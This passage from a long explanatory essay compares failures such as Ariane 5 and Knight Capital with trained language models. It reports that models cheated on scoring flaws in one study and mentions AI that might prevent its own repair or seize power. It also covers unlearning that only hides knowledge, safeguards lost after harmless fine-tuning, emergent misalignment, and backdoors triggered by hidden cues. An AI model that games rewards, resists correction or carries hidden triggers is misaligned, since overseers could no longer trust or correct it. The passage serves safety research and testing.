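The agent wasn't obviously wrong to choose the gem, either. Its training had rewarded both yellow and lines, and only the researchers could say which they had meant. In that sense, goal misgeneralisation depends partly on what the developers intended, so inspecting the model alone could not reveal it.

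Brown and Young also wrote a simple simulation that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It was accurate even for kinds of training they had not used to build it. But their agents dealt with little more than colour and shape in eight-by-eight mazes. A language model can learn to rely on a vast number of features, and its developers may not know which ones to include in such a simulation.

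## Do trained models keep unused behaviours that later changes can bring back?

Training that stops a model from doing something often leaves the ability in place, and a small amount of further training can bring it back. The evidence is strongest for factual knowledge. It is weaker for bad behaviour, since researchers themselves trained much of the behaviour they studied into the models. Some newer removal methods seem to have lasting effects.

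### Removed or only hidden

When a developer trains a model further so that it stops giving out some piece of information, the training may remove the information from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or it may leave the information there and only teach the model not to produce it. Researchers call both "unlearning".

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define exactly what it means to remove information. Their example is a model that knows the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning removes the date, a right answer of 1949 would have led to the same final weights, apart from the randomness of training. Formally, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

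An ordinary test examines only a model's answers, so it cannot show whether the model keeps unused behaviours. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that these answers can mislead. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

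When the researchers trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which had started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The three models had behaved alike before this training, so the difference must have come from what remained in the formerly bilingual model's weights.

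### Old abilities under new training

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had earlier studied models small enough to examine in detail. One model learned to count how often the letter *a* appears in a string, with hardly any practice on *b*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. Given four *a*'s and five *b*'s, the model could therefore get the right answer by counting the *a*'s and adding one.

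That seems to be roughly what the model learned. When Jain and colleagues deleted between 5 and 15 well-chosen neurons, it became better at counting *a*'s again and worse at counting *b*'s. They call the small addition a "wrapper" around the old ability. It was clearest when fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, which is common in practice. Larger changes could alter the underlying calculation, but only if the add-one shortcut did not work on the training strings.

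They also ran an experiment with text closer to ordinary language. They trained models to write simple stories with features such as plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The control was a model whose original training contained no twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist, for the version of the experiment where the suppressed model and the control started at the same level.

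| Steps of retraining | Model trained to stop writing twists | Model that had never learned twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Because the control eventually caught up, only the speed at which the twists returned is evidence that the model had kept the behaviour. That evidence is somewhat noisy, and in other versions of the experiment the fine-tuning had barely worked, leaving twists in up to 69% of stories.

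### Recovering facts from other facts

Deeb and Roger used a test that depends less on speed. They retrained a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten, then checked whether the other forgotten facts came back too. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. If the model could then answer questions that the retraining hadn't covered, the answers must already have been in its weights.

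They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and three unlearning methods. After unlearning all the facts, they retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on another 157. They measured success as follows:

Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method, as long as the unlearning had left the model's other abilities mostly intact. The methods had hidden most of the information instead of removing it.

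The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning the model. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. The questions had four possible answers, so guessing alone gives 25% accuracy, and a recovery rate that low is close to complete removal. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to erase. If so, developers who test an unlearning method on newly added facts will overestimate how well it works on older ones.

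A low recovery rate does not prove that the facts were removed. If a model still stored each fact in a separate part of its weights, retraining on some facts might not bring back the rest. The test also needs separate facts, so it can't easily show whether a model has lost a general skill such as programming.

### Do newer removal methods last?

Some of them last much longer. Lee and colleagues turned their Korean experiment into a method called UNDO. They first suppress the unwanted ability in the usual way, then damage the whole model, and finally repair it by training it to copy the suppressed model's outputs. The damage follows a simple formula:

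damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the model starts again from random weights. Values in between save computing time but make it easier for the ability to return. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one that had never seen the unwanted material, using 60–80% of the computation needed to train such a model. The advantage was less clear on Gemma-2-2B, a larger ready-made model. UNDO still slowed relearning there, but it lowered the score on a general knowledge test by almost 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they did not repair that model for long enough.

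Several more methods look promising. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes how training updates the weights, then tries to revive the forgotten material by fine-tuning on a tenth of it. After this fine-tuning, the best version stayed close to a model that had never learned the material. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that accuracy on forgotten cybersecurity questions after such an attack was much lower than with earlier methods. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), forgotten knowledge did not resurface when the researchers continued training on other material.

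These results come from the methods' own developers, which is a reason for caution. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, an earlier method designed to resist fine-tuning. After trying many training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) still reports the view that existing methods mostly hide knowledge, much as ordinary safety training does.

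The most convincing way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. The stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set, with no visible loss of other abilities. They then fine-tuned the models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

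But the filtered models could still use such information when it appeared in the question, which could happen if they had a search tool. Filtering also requires developers to know in advance what to leave out, and it doesn't help with models they have already trained.

### How a harmless change can weaken a safeguard

O'Brien and colleagues also tested what happens to safeguards when nobody is trying to break them. They compared the filtered models with others protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. In tests before any further training, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on WikiText, a general collection of Wikipedia articles.

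Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and the models could answer the biology questions again. The filtered models' scores did not change.

Since the filtered models did not pick up the missing knowledge from WikiText, the other models must have still had it when the safeguard was in place. A company that adapts a protected model to its own documents makes a similar change. It would test whether the model had learned the documents, but might see no reason to repeat the safety tests, just as Knight saw no reason to test Power Peg when it moved the counter in 2005.

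The change can be very small. *DurableUn* (2026) reports scores for supposedly forgotten material before and after 50 training steps on 200 unrelated examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. The score rose from 0.03 to 0.44 with the simplest unlearning method, and from 0.04 to 0.11 and from 0.01 to 0.22 with two others. It fell to zero with the paper's own method. The paper also reports that forgotten material can return after quantization, a common way to shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely. Developers may not think of quantization as a change to the model's behaviour.

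These experiments show that a safeguard can fail even when later changes to the model do not involve the subject the safeguard covers. They measured knowledge, mostly through test questions, and O'Brien and colleagues had not trained their models to hold conversations. The results therefore do not show that a chatbot adapted in this way would start helping people make weapons.

### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

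Fine-tuning can also produce bad behaviour that developers had not seen in the model before. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises and extends those experiments. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not misbehave, so coding practice alone was not the cause. Models that wrote the same insecure code when users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, also seemed not to misbehave. Betley and colleagues inferred that the apparent intention behind the code mattered.

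The original experiments already showed signs that the effect depended on context. When prompts resembled coding tasks, the share of misaligned answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rose from 20% to 65%. In another case, "Evil Numbers", the misbehaviour appeared only when the question shared features with the training data. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), that data consisted of number sequences from a model instructed to be malicious, and included numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

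Dubiński and colleagues then tested whether common remedies remove the problem, such as mixing the bad examples with ordinary ones or training on ordinary examples afterwards. They asked the models the same eight open-ended questions with and without a cue from the bad training data. The first row of the table gives the result for one question, and the other rows give averages.

| Training | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
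|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% recipes for poisonous fish dishes, 80% normal recipes | The question mentions a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o: 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | An instruction to answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | The same instruction | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | The question mentions preparing a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

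Mixing in a small amount of ordinary chat was enough to make GPT-4o look safe in the standard test, although it still misbehaved in a quarter of its answers when the cue was present. The last row also corrects the original conclusion about teaching, at least for GPT-4.1. (GPT-4o showed almost no effect there.)

The third row is the closest to a behaviour that a developer has trained away, but it is also the weakest result. The 0.41% is only about ten of 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions from each of three models). The researchers interpret this as showing that the later training reduced the misbehaviour but did not eliminate it. It seems at least as important that training on 10,000 ordinary examples removed nearly all of it.

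A cue can trigger a behaviour without any change to the model's weights. A developer who adds only a formatting instruction to a product could therefore set off behaviour that earlier tests missed.

### Was the bad behaviour there before?

Other groups have reproduced emergent misalignment in many models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), for example, found it at rates of about 17% to 35% across models and subjects. These groups disagree about whether narrow training revives something already in the model or teaches it something new.

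*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that fine-tuning revives behaviour the model had already learned. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing has learned to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, and on this view fine-tuning on insecure code shifts it towards one of them. The paper's main evidence is that the relevant internal structure could be identified before any harmful fine-tuning, and that intervening on it affected the behaviour.

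Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) think the talk of evil characters is misleading. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, before training a model on harmful examples, they measured how close its internal activity on those examples was to its activity on 822 test prompts. The closer a prompt was to the examples, the more "evil" the model's answer tended to be after training. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Averaging the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts probably makes this correlation look stronger than it would for single prompts. Before harmful training, the correlation was only −0.07.

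Li and colleagues also rewrote the training data in a different form without changing its content, for example by turning bad medical advice into code or insecure code into advice. This cut the effect by about half on average. When they instructed a model to act as an evil character, distance no longer mattered, which suggests that fine-tuning does something different from switching characters.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts where it will misbehave afterwards. But such predictions do not settle the dispute. The original model may contain a malicious character that harmful training makes easier to reach in some situations than in others. Or it may only represent some situations as similar, so that newly learned behaviour spreads between them. The second possibility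 would make emergent misalignment related to goal misgeneralisation and a poor example of an unused behaviour coming back.

Superficial features of the training data can also make it hard to measure whether retraining has removed a behaviour. Rao and colleagues trained one model, Qwen2.5-14B, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice seemed to have no effect. This result depended on the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers made the lengths similar, the risky advice could misalign the model again.

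Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues add in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that measured rates of misalignment depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the cutoff for a bad answer. A test may also count a model as misaligned when it has only become less capable. They compared eight models and 13 sets of training data, and found that models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in quite different ways.

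### Planted and unplanned behaviours

The evidence is clearest for behaviours that researchers plant on purpose. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues showed that planted bad behaviour can survive later safety training. Dubiński and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained models on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 whose answers fitted Adolf Hitler's biography and used an unusual format. The models behaved normally without that format, but with it they gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time.

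Such experiments show that a model can keep a behaviour that ordinary tests never reveal. They provide little evidence of how often this happens by accident, because the experimenters designed both the behaviour and the cue that triggers it.

In the fish and insecure-code experiments, the researchers chose the bad examples but did not intend to create a cue. The models learned one from what the examples had in common. This could also happen with a company's training data, since a few bad examples can easily end up among many good ones. However, the experiments used far more bad data than a careful developer would knowingly allow.

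The most realistic case of bad behaviour that Dubiński and colleagues cite is a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Their models learned to cheat on tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and became more broadly misaligned as a result. Safety training on conversations removed the misalignment from conversational tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the models carried out tasks as agents. The training process was realistic, but the researchers designed the experiment to look for this problem.

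The evidence from normal training is much better for knowledge. The historical dates in Deeb and Roger's tests and the biology in O'Brien's unfiltered models came from ordinary training text, and nobody planted them. But none of these studies documents a released product in which a routine update revived a harmful behaviour that the developer had trained away. Such cases may be rare, or companies may seldom publish enough about their updates for outsiders to notice them.

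### What developers can check after a change

The easiest precaution is to repeat all the safety tests after any change to the weights, including quantization and fine-tuning on harmless data. This would have caught the failure of circuit breaking after the WikiText training, but not the misbehaviour in the table above, because the standard questions lacked the cue.

Developers who know what is in their training data can add cues from it to their tests. For insecure code, this means asking ordinary questions in the format of a coding task. Someone who receives a finished model from another company usually can't do this, and guessing the cues is very hard. In another experiment with the Hitler data, Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training examples, to discourage the model from adopting the character when the instruction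 was absent. This nearly or completely stopped the behaviour in seven of ten models. But when a test included the same instruction, the models almost always claimed to be Hitler, and some did so even when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

Adding an instruction like this during training is called inoculation prompting, and Anthropic uses it for its Claude models. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced misalignment by 75–90% in their more realistic setting. Dubiński and colleagues found that it left fewer cue-dependent problems when models trained on their own answers or on written reasoning. It seems useful if developers also test models with the instruction present and with variations on it.

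Rare misbehaviour also takes many samples to find. If a model misbehaves in 0.41% of its answers when the right cue is present, and the answers are independent, the chance that none of 100 such answers will be bad is 0.9959¹⁰⁰ ≈ 66%. A tester would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one.

A more demanding check is to try to restore the behaviour with brief fine-tuning. This reveals abilities that no prompt in the test set would, but it requires access to the weights and several attempts with different settings. It also needs a comparison, such as a model that never had the ability, because almost any model can learn to write plot twists with enough training.

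### Looking inside the model

Inspecting a model's internals could in principle avoid having to guess the right prompt. Jain and colleagues did this with probes, simple programs that try to read a particular piece of information from a model's internal activity. Their probes could often still recover the count of *a*'s after the model had learned to count *b*'s, and still detect plot twists in models trained not to write them. But they had trained the models themselves and knew exactly what to look for.

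Probes can also miss knowledge that is still there. Deeb and Roger point out that probes extract little from models treated with RMU, a common unlearning method that disrupts internal activity on dangerous subjects. But people have recovered the knowledge from such models with cleverly worded prompts. A probe reads the activity that a particular prompt produces, so it may find nothing if that prompt doesn't make the model use the information.

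Efforts to find a general internal sign of misalignment have had mixed results. Earlier research had suggested that models misaligned by different data share nearly the same "misalignment direction", a pattern of internal activity that researchers can add or remove to change the behaviour. Li and colleagues confirmed this for models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice, whose directions had an average similarity of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were practically unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

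Rao and colleagues looked for sudden turns in how the weights changed during training, which earlier research had linked to the start of misalignment. They found one in the first round of risky advice but none in the later rounds.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* compared models before and after harmful fine-tuning and ranked the internal features that had changed most. Features linked to manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to get around a model's rules had strengthened, while those linked to refusals and empathy had weakened. This is encouraging, but most of the 200 features at each end of the ranking had no apparent connection with safety, and people had to sort through them by hand. The method also required a misaligned model to examine, which a developer checking an apparently well-behaved model for an unknown behaviour would not have.

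## How far does the comparison between these accidents and trained models hold?

The two accidents are most useful for showing how an undetected fault causes damage. They are less helpful for understanding how a trained model acquires such a fault or how its developers could find it.

### How writers on AI have used the accidents

Writers on AI usually cite Knight as a warning about speed. In *The Financial World of AI*, a Future of Life Institute article, Davey (2017) discusses Knight alongside the views of Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who studies AI in finance. Wellman thinks trading agents are hard to control because they respond very fast, are easy to copy, act independently and adapt to their surroundings. Power Peg did not adapt, but the other traits fit it well enough. The SEC's findings do not support Davey's claims that Knight had activated its testing software or that one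 line of code caused the loss.

AI and Faith quotes Paul Scharre, whose report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) deals with military systems, as saying that Knight demonstrates "the risk of using an autonomous system in a high-stakes application", especially when people cannot intervene. (The same account wrongly says that the accident bankrupted Knight.) An essay on Edge calls the accident a preview of the dangers of autonomous software, on the grounds that mindless machines cannot question their actions or understand their context. That description fits Power Peg better than a current language model. In Anthropic's incidents, for example, one model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

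*The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017) is a blog post about Nancy Leveson's study of five accidents, including Ariane 5. It discusses what the designers of self-driving cars might learn from them.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) make a more direct comparison with dormant code. They assessed 15 published designs for trading agents that run on language models and checked the released code of seven. One release, ContestTrade, has a mechanism that its program never calls. Another, FinMem, has a cautious mode that is commented out (marked so that the computer skips it). They liken both to Power Peg.

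The likeness is weak, because commented-out code cannot run until somebody edits the file, and both of the commented-out features are safeguards rather than dangerous functions. A better parallel is that none of the seven releases enforces a position limit outside the model, much as Knight's $2 million limit was not connected to anything. The releases also cannot send orders until somebody connects them to a broker.

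These writers all focus on speed, oversight and controls. Comparing the accidents with how a model learns goes beyond those concerns, and the case for it has to come mostly from the experiments on models.

### A clean record under other conditions

The comparison is close when it comes to testing. Engineers trusted the reused unit because it had worked on Ariane 4, although Ariane 5 would fly a different path. Developers can trust a model in the same way because it scores well on a standard test. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 did equally well on ordinary pictures, but those scores were almost no help in predicting how each copy would do on pixelated ones.

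Like Ariane's engineers, other developers often trust old software. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a small survey of developers, 19% of respondents said they had verified and validated the software they reused, and 56% said they had not. A quarter reported bugs specific to reuse.

Power Peg is a poor example of this problem because Knight had broken it in 2005, so it had no correct behaviour left to carry into new conditions. Its closest match among the experiments on models is the safeguard that stopped working after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. The match is imperfect because the fine-tuning brought back an ability that still worked, whereas Power Peg had lost its ability to stop.

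### Assumptions nobody wrote down

*Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) describes the Ariane failure as a clash between fact and a design assumption about the physical environment. Training data can contain such assumptions too. In the CoinRun training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent had no information that this might change.

An engineer who knew how BH depended on velocity could have read its limit in the Ariane 5 code and calculated whether the new trajectory would exceed it. But the CoinRun agent's weights contain no readable statement about the coin's position, so researchers had to infer from the agent's behaviour what it had learned. Lions's recommendation to review all flight software for hidden assumptions therefore has no direct equivalent for a trained model, although probes can recover some of what a model represents.

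The gap is narrower in practice. Although anyone on the Ariane programme could have read the conversion code, nobody checked it against the new flight path.

The obvious alternative is to write the assumptions down beforehand, but people in AI safety disagree about whether that can work. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued for adopting the safety practices of other engineering fields, including specifications that run to hundreds of pages. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who worked at an engineering firm before turning to AI safety, replies in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly anything a capable person can.) The designers of a sensor know what it should measure, how often, and how much error is acceptable. Byrnes argues that nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and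 runs a company, because the AI would be valuable for doing things nobody had thought of. He suspects that a useful specification would have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions, but says he doesn't know how to write one.

A commenter on his post points out that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots' behavior, and that these keep growing as the models improve. That is a fair reply for current products. But the SRI had a far more exact specification than any chatbot has, and its supplier followed it. The problem was what the partners had left out of that specification, and one for a general-purpose model could omit much more.

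### One flight path or a great many

Ariane 5 had one planned trajectory, and a single realistic simulation of it would have exposed the fault, but no single file lists the conditions that a general-purpose model will meet. Suppose its tasks vary in 20 features, each either present or absent. That makes 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, which would take 12 days to test at one second each. With 40 features, testing would take about 35,000 years.

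This difference has more to do with generality than with training. A model that only reads the amounts on one company's invoices has fairly predictable inputs, while the ordinary program at NATS failed only when six conditions occurred together. Some model failures are also so broad that almost any changed test will reveal them. For example, shuffling the options exposes a model that always chooses option A. Simulations like the one that Ariane 5 needed are therefore good at finding broad faults, but much less reliable at finding misbehaviour that depends on an unusual cue.

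### Identical copies

The comparison holds best for redundancy. Both SRIs failed because they ran the same software on nearly the same input, and copies of one AI model likewise have the same weights.

Wang and Saxena measured how this could affect a market. They recorded how three commercial models reacted to news and prices, then simulated hundreds of agents that held the same stock and made the same decisions as those models. Without agents, a fake headline lowered the price by only 0.1%. The table shows how often the headline caused a crash when agents were present. A crash means a fall to at least 5% below the stock's true value.

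| Agents in the market | Crashes with 200 agents | Crashes with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| All on one model (DeepSeek) | 93% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| One model, given five investor personalities | 4% | 100% |
| One model, with each agent on its own timetable | 0% | 13% |

Mixing models hardly helped, because all three sold on this headline. It would have helped more with two of the real hoaxes that Wang and Saxena replayed, because one of the models held its shares in those cases. Staggering the agents' decisions helped much more than mixing models, since other traders could then absorb the sales.

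The simulated stock was thinly traded and each agent sold everything in a single order, so these figures do not predict what would happen on a real exchange. But the models' decisions were measured rather than assumed, and they show that a backup from another company is not necessarily independent.

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests that if 99.9% of an AI's copies behave well, engineers could tolerate the rest by building a reliable system from unreliable parts. As with the two SRIs, this works only if the copies fail independently. If the same odd input misleads all of them, a majority vote is no better than a single copy. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly examines whether methods for making models safe fail separately or together.

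### A small trigger and the power to act

At Knight, a flag set to "yes" started a function that could send orders to the market. In experiments on trained models, a phrase about a fishing trip or a class could similarly bring out behaviour that a model didn't otherwise show. But the flag worked every time on the eighth server, and anyone who read the old code could have seen what it did. The phrases worked only some of the time, and the researchers found them because they knew the training data.

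What a trigger can do depends mostly on what the system has access to. The same bad decision is harmless in a simulation and expensive in a live trading account. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, express this by splitting the expected loss into three factors:

Expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes harm × average loss when it does

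The chance that a failure causes harm depends on how much the system can do before anyone stops it. With invented numbers, if one software installation in 1,000 fails, 90% of failures cause harm and the average loss from a harmful failure is $400 million, the expected loss per installation is 0.001 × 0.9 × $400 million = $360,000. A limit on the system's actions that blocks nine out of ten harmful failures reduces this to $36,000, even if nobody finds the fault. Such limits are attractive for trained models because their faults are hard to find.

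Srivastava and Sah apply the formula less convincingly to Knight. They assume a maximum loss of $500 million and a 90% chance that failure leads to harm, then calculate from the actual loss that each installation had a 98% chance of failing. A maximum of $1 billion would have given 49%. The calculation also treats a single loss as an average, and a firm whose installations failed 98% of the time would not have survived until 2012.

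Limits also need careful design. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses Knight as a case study for governing AI agents and recommends checking every server, removing dead code, sorting alerts by urgency and rolling back automatically. The first three would have helped, but Knight's rollback spread Power Peg to the other seven servers, and an automatic one might have done so sooner. A company that rolled back its model could make the same mistake if the model's instructions and tools had changed since the earlier version.

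Wang and Saxena found a similar problem with a stop-loss, which sells shares once the price falls to a set level. In 400 of 450 simulated shocks, the stop-loss caused the price to fall by more than half, because each wave of sales set off the next. Halting the agents worked much better, and no run crashed when a rule outside the model also froze orders after a sharp fall. Like the SRI's shutdown rule, the stop-loss made sense for one faulty unit but not for many units that reacted identically.

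### Stopping, or carrying on towards the wrong aim

The SRI stopped and signalled that it had failed. A model with the wrong aim may give no such signal. The agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres avoided obstacles as skilfully as ever, so a monitor that checked only for crashes or clumsy movement would not have detected the problem.

The accidents make trained models look safer than they are, because neither involved a system competently pursuing the wrong aim. The closest case is Ariane's main computer, which competently corrected a deviation that had not happened. But its aim was still right, and it would have steered properly with good attitude data. The agent in the sphere experiment could observe its penalties and carried on anyway. Power Peg also carried on, but it only repeated one step with a broken count.

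Trained models can also sometimes handle situations that their developers never considered, which neither accident illustrates. The Ariane conversion was bound to fail for any value above the limit, however often it ran. But Gopher handled one or three unknowns after seeing only examples with two, and the CoinRun agent that kept learning during the test went for the coin.

A system that keeps learning also becomes different from the version its developers tested. An engineer can at least be sure that the code in an inertial reference system (SRI) is the same on the launch pad as it was in the laboratory.

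### What makes a first failure survivable

Ariane 5 flew again just under 17 months after its first flight, while Knight lost its independence within a year, mainly because governments backed the rocket financially and Knight's loss exceeded its cash. It also helped that the rocket carried no crew, that investigators could examine the wreckage, and that there was no second launch until the repairs were complete.

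*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses Knight alongside the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS system could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. MCAS did this in response to faulty sensor data on a Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019, killing 157. After a worldwide grounding of about 20 months, regulators required MCAS to compare the two sensors, limited how often it could activate and preserved the pilots' authority over it. These changes addressed the cause, but only after the second crash. A popular AI model runs for many customers at once, so a failure could recur many times before anyone understands the first one.

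A small failure, such as Knight's loss in October 2011, is a useful warning only if people ask what else could go wrong in the same way.

### Patching code and retraining a model

Some repairs remove one instance of a problem, and others remove a whole class, as Ariane 5's new response to exceptions did.

*AI Risk in Terms of Unstable Nuclear Software* doubts that retraining can prevent failures developers haven't foreseen. It describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that has learned to fill its bag with dirt rather than to keep rooms clean. The robot works well until it first encounters a potted plant and empties the soil into its bag. Retraining it among potted plants is easy, but its developers cannot be sure they have thought of everything else it might empty into the bag.

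The CoinRun results are a little more encouraging, because moving the coin in a few training levels also improved the agent's behaviour in levels it had never seen. But to make that change, someone had to know that the coin's position mattered.

Retraining also has wider unwanted effects than a patch. An engineer who patches a program can list the lines that changed, but retraining adjusts numbers that the model may use for many tasks, and there is no list of the behaviours affected. The difference is one of degree. Knight's engineers presumably knew which code they had moved in 2005 and still overlooked the effect on Power Peg, but a developer who has retrained a model has less idea of where to look.

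A third option is to put the repair outside the model. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) tested such repairs by giving newer AI models tasks on which coding agents had once failed, with and without the fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the five tasks, and only one of the old failures still occurred without its fix. In all three runs of that task without the fix, the agent added a new item but left the totals in the documentation out of date. When an automatic check blocked the change and listed the wrong totals, the agent corrected them in both of the runs it completed.

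The other three failures did not occur with or without the fix, so a developer who tested only with the fix might have wrongly concluded that it prevented them. Three runs are also very few, since a failure that occurs in 63% of runs has about a 5% chance (0.37³) of not appearing in any of the three.

### Can AI developers rely on repair?

The case for relying on repair starts from the fact that most technology has improved this way. People already use AI for many low-stakes tasks, which steadily produces small failures to learn from. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that "detection is more important than prevention". He says he states his points without caveats, and the step from detection to repair is an inference. But a developer who notices a failure early can at least withdraw the model. Davey reports that Wellman similarly hopes experience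 with today's systems will provide lessons for much more advanced ones.

The repaired behaviour would also have to carry over to new situations. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that it is at least plausible that models trained with today's methods will keep following instructions even when they have far more power to act than they had in training. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that those who disagree have no standard argument that anyone could answer.

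Byrnes argues that trial and error works if developers can run unlimited low-stakes tests of the thing they care about. He expects that they eventually won't be able to, because no safe test can reproduce a world in which large numbers of AIs invent new technologies and have the chance to take power permanently. The first failure in such a world might leave nobody able to repair it. He thinks gradual progress does not help, just as testing a nuclear weapon with a tenth of the yield, and then two tenths, does not make the full-sized test safe if that test might ignite the atmosphere.

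When a commenter suggested aiming for 99.99% reliability on narrow tasks, he answered that a car can be that reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. He thinks only a deep understanding of the system would justify confidence outside the tested conditions. His example is a sensor package that former colleagues built for the Parker Solar Probe. The package worked the first time the probe entered the Sun's outer atmosphere.

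Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, rejects some comparisons of this kind. According to a summary of his *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he thinks machine learning is unlike computer security, partly because a model in training is less exposed to adversaries. That objection does not apply to Ariane 5 or Knight, which failed without any attacker. An objection that does apply to them comes from a commenter on *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's 2023 post about a failed SpaceX launch. The commenter argues that rocket companies often choose to learn from failures because they can tolerate them, so their explosions are poor evidence that people could not get something right the first time if they had to.

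Ariane 5 poses a problem for both sides. Repair worked only because the failure ended within seconds and left the rocket's owners free to investigate. Byrnes's alternative doesn't guarantee success either, since the Ariane programme had exact specifications and extensive reviews but still lost its first rocket to a fault that was open to inspection.

Barak's emphasis on detection seems reasonable for AI systems that people can switch off and whose worst mistakes their owners can pay for. It is much harder to defend for a system that could prevent its own repair. *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster?*, a November 2025 essay named after the space shuttle lost in 1986, argues that AI has not yet had a disaster large enough to force a complete rethinking of safety standards. One of its precedents is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed or seriously injured six patients in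 the 1980s. Its designers had replaced hardware fail-safes, which would have worked whatever the software did, with code.
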